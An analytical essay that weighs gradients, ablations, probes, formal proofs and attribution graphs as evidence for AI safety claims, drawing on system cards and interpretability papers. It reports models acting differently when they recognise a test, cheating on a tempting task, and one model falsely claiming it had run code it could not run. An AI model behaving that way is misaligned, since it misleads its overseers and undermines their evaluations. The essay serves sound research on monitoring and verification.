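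Developers do make claims of absence about whole models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely. It gives four arguments: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of the training used, and the company's alignment assessment. Each alone supports a verdict no stronger than "unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how well they combine. If each independently cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. If they share a weakness, the combined factor could be much smaller. One possible shared weakness is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

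### Removing a behaviour

The claim that removing a component removes a behaviour is about an intervention, so the best evidence comes from removing the component and observing the behaviour. A gradient can predict the result, but the prediction would be wrong if backup components started to respond only partway through the ablation.

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) tested removal where they knew the right answer. They trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to promote one of three causes: a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemaic epicycles or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then searched the activations for directions that a reference panel of other models couldn't account for, and intervened on these directions while the model ran. The promotion rate fell to zero in all six combinations of model and cause.

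This is strong evidence that the interventions worked on those prompts, but weaker evidence that they did nothing else. The promotion rate on matched control prompts stayed at zero, which shows that the interventions didn't cause promotion but doesn't show that they left other abilities intact. Wu and Che also planted each cause through a small, compact change to the weights, whereas a behavior that a model learns over its whole training may be spread more widely and have more backup mechanisms.

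### Stability under small changes

Here the gradient seems to be the right measure, since stability is about how much small changes matter. But a gradient covers only one point, and a claim about every change up to size r needs the steepest slope anywhere within that distance. If L is the greatest length that the gradient reaches there, then

|M(a + d) − M(a)| ≤ L‖d‖

for every displacement d no longer than r. Take ReLU(x − 3) at x = 2. Within 0.5 of this point the slope is zero everywhere, so no change of that size can affect the output. Within 2 of it the slope reaches 1, and the formula allows a change of up to 2. The largest change that actually occurs is 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero in both cases, so it can't tell the safe range from the unsafe one.

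Relying on the gradient at a point can make an image classifier look safer than it is. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, and usually finds such changes by following the gradient. Some defences seemed to work because this search failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven depended on gradients that gave the search no useful direction. The harmful changes still existed, and other search methods defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

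A classifier that rounds its input to the nearest whole number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, yet moving the input from 2.49 to 2.51 changes the rounded value from 2 to 3. Similarly, intervening on a component whose gradient is close to zero may still change a network's output substantially.

### Keeping a monitor working

A claim that a monitor works is a claim about association, because the monitor's signal must correlate with the behaviour but need not affect anything. Suppose component a drives refusals, and component b copies a but feeds into nothing. Every gradient and ablation effect for b is zero, but b predicts refusals as well as a does.

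b might not remain a copy, because further training could change it without affecting the model's answers. If causal evidence shows that the behaviour stops whenever the signal is absent, even after researchers allow for backups, then the behaviour can't continue while the monitor reads zero. Without such evidence, the only test is to try the monitor on new kinds of prompt and on later versions of the model. Joshi and colleagues cite several cases in which probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) failed once the inputs changed.

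### Gradients as a screen

Three positions on the evidence follow from these differences. The most permissive accepts gradients as a way of deciding what to examine:

1. Large models have too many components for researchers to patch each one.
2. A gradient comes from the network's activity on a real input, so it avoids the unnatural states that patches can create.
3. Exact patches will correct any estimate that is too high.
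4. Components that matter rarely have estimates close to zero.

The third premise holds as long as we can run enough patches. Faster hardware has weakened the first premise, at least for one layer or one type of component at a time.

The second is only partly right. The gradient is computed at a natural state, but if two components always have equal values, any change to one alone, however small, produces a state that does not occur naturally.

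Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) describes attribution patching as a way to find candidates for intervention tests, and leaves open whether it or its refinements approximate ablation effects well enough. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, reports that gradient estimates at the end of training were anti-correlated with the measured patch effects, so the components that mattered more tended to have lower estimates. The paper connects this with very small gradients and uses integrated gradients instead. Small gradients are likely if the metric is the loss and the trained network gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

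Even a good screen supports some claims better than others. Suppose 50 components matter and the screen finds each with 98% probability. It will almost certainly find some of them, which is enough to claim that a component drives the behaviour. Claiming that no components matter beyond those found requires finding all 50, and the chance of that is only about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) if the misses are independent.

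### Interventions as the standard

A second position holds that only interventions can support a safety claim:

1. A safety claim describes what would happen if something were different.
2. Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't establish a claim on a higher rung.
3. A readout involves no change to the network, and a gradient describes only an infinitely small one.
4. So the evidence must come from an intervention of the size and kind that the claim describes.

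Joshi and colleagues hold a similar view. They point out that verifying safety involves questions such as whether an output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. They also hold that interventions are not enough, since patching identifies one sufficient way to change a behaviour, whereas necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input.

That last step seems too strict for neural networks. A researcher can run the same prompt with a component intact and again with it ablated, keeping everything else the same, including the random numbers used for sampling. Comparing the two runs shows the counterfactual effect for that prompt and that replacement, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with the drug and with the placebo. Joshi and colleagues are right that one still has to specify what stays fixed, and they leave open the question of when patching in transformers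 matches a true counterfactual. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about other prompts and what the replaced activation represents.

The first premise also has exceptions. A monitor can work even if the signal it reads has no causal role, and a bound on the gradient is the natural evidence for a claim about very small changes. Interventions can mislead too, because each one measures the effect of one chosen replacement and may succeed through a route that the network never normally uses.

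Some researchers would judge methods by results instead of by the ladder. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others think researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would bring a real goal closer, and count that success as progress. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would succeed on the proxy but fail in deployment. This is a fair objection to using a proxy as proof of safety. It is much weaker when the aim is to choose between two tools, because a small advantage on a realistic task may be enough.

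### Group tests and guarantees

The most demanding position starts from the claims of absence:

1. Many safety claims cover every component of a network, or every input of some kind.
2. Language models contain components that can replace one another and components that cancel.
3. Gradients and single interventions can both miss them.
4. So these claims need group interventions or a proof.

The experiments on backup heads support the second and third premises well. The conclusion doesn't extend to claims that a part drives a behaviour, because one patch can be enough to show that. There are also far too many groups to test them all, and replacing many activations at once makes an unnatural state more likely. A proof avoids testing groups one by one because it covers a whole range of values together.

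*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces ways of finding circuits with such proofs. The guarantees cover every input in a continuous range, or every value that patches might give to the components outside the circuit. For example, suppose the output is a + 0.1b, the circuit contains only a, and b can take any value from 0 to 1. Changing b can move the output by at most 0.1. If a is 0.8 and the answer depends on whether the output exceeds 0.5, no allowed value of b can change the answer. Verification software finds similar limits for a whole network by carrying upper and lower bounds through its layers. The paper encodes the network and its circuit together so the software can check one against the other.

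It also offers guarantees that a circuit is minimal, but these depend on a property it calls circuit monotonicity. Roughly, this means that adding components to a working circuit never stops it from working. Without this property, a search that drops one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit. For example, if a, b and c are all 1, the sum a + b − c is 1. Removing any single component changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though a alone also gives 1. Monotonicity prevents this because if a alone worked, a and b together would too, so the search could drop c.

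A minimal circuit may not be the only one. In the same example, b alone also gives 1, so there are two circuits of one component each. Proving that a circuit is minimal therefore doesn't show that no other part produces the behaviour.

*Certified Circuits* proves something different, namely that the result of a circuit search would stay the same if someone edited a limited number of examples in the dataset. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a technique called randomised smoothing, which in its general form works like this:

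1. Delete most of the examples at random and search for a circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this many times, and count how often each component appears.
3. Keep components that appear often, reject those that appear rarely, and abstain on those in between.

Suppose each example has a 10% chance of surviving the deletion. If someone adds or removes three examples, the chance that a random sample includes any of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The edit can't affect the other samples, so a component that appeared in 90% of samples before the edit must appear in at least about 63% afterwards. If the rule is to keep components that appear in more than half of the samples, this one stays.

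The paper reports that certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones, reproduced the behaviour better and worked better on unfamiliar data. But the certificate covers only the search, not the network. If the search scores components with single ablations, it will reject both members of a redundant pair in every sample, and their absence will be certified as stable. The paper warns against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour.

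Scale is the main practical objection. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* tested its method on the standard vision networks that verification researchers use, which are tiny compared with current language models. It is also hard to define mathematically which inputs a proof about harmful requests should cover. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find it unclear whether any current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

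### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs combine gradients with interventions. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the graphs use cross-layer transcoders. These are networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers using features, which are units that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than neurons.

For a single prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the real model. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, and multiplying an activation by a gradient gives each contribution exactly. Saturated attention causes no approximation errors in this simplified model because the attention weights are fixed.

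However, the real model's attention responds to changes. Suppose a head reads from two positions with values of 2 and 0, and a feature's only role is to raise the first position's score from −2 to 6. Removing the feature lowers the weight on that position from 0.998 to 0.119, so the head's output falls from about 2.00 to 0.24. Because the graph freezes the attention weights, it attributes none of this drop to the feature.

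Researchers therefore check a graph by suppressing or strengthening a group of its features in the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If they do, this is interventional evidence for that route on that prompt. The check can't find features the graph left out, so it supports claims about what drives a behaviour much better than claims that nothing else drives it.

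### Evidence in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In 2026, Anthropic's cards included evidence from inside its Claude models, much of it about whether a model behaves differently when it interprets a situation as a test.

Some of this evidence came from steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations or suppresses one. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes that model's card, which reports that suppressing representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic gave two readings. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also recognise misuse this way in real use. The intervention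 shows that the representations affect behaviour, but not which reading is right, because both predict the same result. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 and again called the effect modest, although it was slightly larger for deception and important omissions than in earlier models.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview also includes steering experiments. According to the summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, adding directions associated with positive emotion made destructive actions more common, and adding directions associated with negative emotion made them less common.

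Claims about what a model knows or intends have relied more on readouts. In June, Anthropic reported interpretability evidence that Claude Mythos 5 is aware when some of its reckless actions are transgressive. The Mythos 5.1 card, published in September, describes the method in more detail. A second network translates an activation into a plain-language sentence. Another Claude model then looks for places where these sentences differ from what the model being studied wrote.

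In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the new version won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The translations at that point described the model as inventing the experiment.

This is good evidence that the report didn't match the facts, but the transcript alone would also establish that. The readout adds the claim that the model represented the report as false. To show that this representation affected the report, researchers would have to change it and see whether the false report disappeared. Anthropic's account of this analysis includes no such test. The examples also don't show how common the behaviour is in the released model, because monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts and the activations came from an early version.

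The gap between readout and effect is wider in the next release. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the November card for Mythos 5.2 gave 43% of audit transcripts a high score for test awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The scoring definition requires that the awareness shape a substantive choice, which is a causal claim. But the score comes from a judge model that decides from readouts whether they connect to an action. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is sound, because a judge can find a convincing connection between a thought and an action even if the action would have happened anyway.

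Changing the prompt can estimate the effect without touching the model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. In Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). Every internal state came from a real prompt, so unnatural states could not have distorted the result. But the experiment used only one conspicuous task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Changing the prompt also can't identify which components respond to the added line.

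### A readable signal that did not correct errors

Basu and colleagues tested whether a clear internal signal lets researchers fix a model's mistakes. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 medical cases, of which 144 involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a suicide risk. The model's answers identified only 65 of the hazards (45%). Yet a linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

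They describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior, but an AUROC and a detection rate measure different things. A fairer comparison uses the probe's detection rate at Qwen's false alarm rate, which was about 16% of the harmless cases. At that rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.982 must detect at least 88% of the hazards, so the gap is still at least 43 points.

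Part of the probe's success may come from detecting the source of a case rather than a hazard. Physicians wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while the other half were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Testing the probe on the physicians' cases alone would show how much of the signal is about hazards.

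Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the errors with several interventions.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, patching along a direction at layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, raising 20 hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
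| Steerling-8B, suppressing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, suppressing random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Steerling-8B is a model whose computation passes through a layer of labelled concepts, which people can adjust directly. Adjusting the hazard concepts did no better than adjusting random ones. Strong steering in Qwen gave the best result and would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144.

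The results count against the assumption that a signal that can be read from a model can also be used to control it. They don't show that the hazard signal has no effect on Qwen's answers, because the steering didn't change only that signal. The steering direction was the difference between average activations on detected and missed hazards, and its cosine similarity with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases was only 0.50. The probe read an average over all the words in the prompt, whereas the steering changed only the last position. Raising either the hazard-related features or random features changed no outcomes, so that intervention may have been too weak to test anything.

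The probe could still be useful despite the failure to correct errors. A clinic could use it to send suspicious cases to a physician. The signal would have to keep predicting hazards among real patients, but it wouldn't need to influence the model's answers. The study's real messages contained only 12 hazards, too few to show how reliably the signal would predict them.
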